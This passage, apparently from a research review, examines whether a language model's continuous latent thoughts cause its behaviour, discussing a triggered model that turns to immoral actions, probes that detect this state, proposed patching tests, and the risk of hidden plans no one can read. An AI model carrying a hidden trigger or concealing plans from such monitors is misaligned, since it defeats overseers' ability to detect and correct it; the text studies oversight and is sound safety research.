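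The model may also have written out some of its reasoning instead of doing it in continuous thoughts. Training ended with ten thoughts in place of five written steps, but 30% of the examples came from earlier stages. With only six thoughts, the model may write out the last two steps before the action, as it learned to do in the third stage. The published examples show only the actions, so we can't tell whether this happened.

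A better test would be to take the thoughts from a run with both triggers and insert them into a run with O alone. If the action became immoral, the thoughts would be carrying the armed state. If it stayed moral, the trigger in the prompt would be the more likely cause. Ramjee acknowledges that the study demonstrates detection but not intervention, so it has found only a correlation between the thoughts and the behaviour.

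### What this means for oversight

If a continuous thought is only a placeholder, its content doesn't affect what the model does, so it can't carry a hidden plan. But a harmful plan could still form in the ordinary layers while the model reads the prompt. The content of the thoughts may also have no effect on one task but matter on another, as with GPT-2 on ProsQA and GSM8K respectively. A test on a harmless benchmark therefore can't rule out hidden plans on other tasks.

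If the answer depends on a continuous thought, that thought could hold a plan that no one can read. It would also be a useful place to intervene, because removing the plan should change the model's behaviour.

Being able to read a thought doesn't show that it drives the behaviour. In Liang and Pan's arithmetic model, a probe could read the intermediate value from all six thoughts, but patching the last two restored no correct answers. Aswal and colleagues likewise argue that readouts aren't specific enough to identify a mechanism. *CALR* (2026), which studies visual reasoning, separately requires that the answer rely on the thoughts and that the thoughts carry the reasoning.

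A probe that only detects a correlation can still be useful. Ramjee's probe could warn of the trigger even if the thoughts had no effect on the model's behaviour. In that case, though, editing the thoughts wouldn't prevent the immoral action, and further training might remove the warning sign without removing the behaviour. Overseers who rely on a probe therefore need to know whether the thoughts cause the behaviour or only correlate with it.

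### Evidence from larger models

None of these studies runs a causal test on continuous thoughts in a frontier-scale model. The visual models with published sizes have three or seven billion parameters, and Ramjee's model has 124 million. The largest text models trained with continuous thoughts, including those of Chang and colleagues, have about eight billion. The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) lists many methods built on models of similar size and one built on a model with 12 billion parameters.

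Results from the larger text models suggest that continuous thoughts matter less as the base model improves, but this may be because the tasks become too easy for it. A frontier model could answer school arithmetic directly and still need its thoughts for a problem that takes a person several days. Testing this requires access to the model's hidden states, so for a closed model the developer would have to run the test or give outside researchers access.
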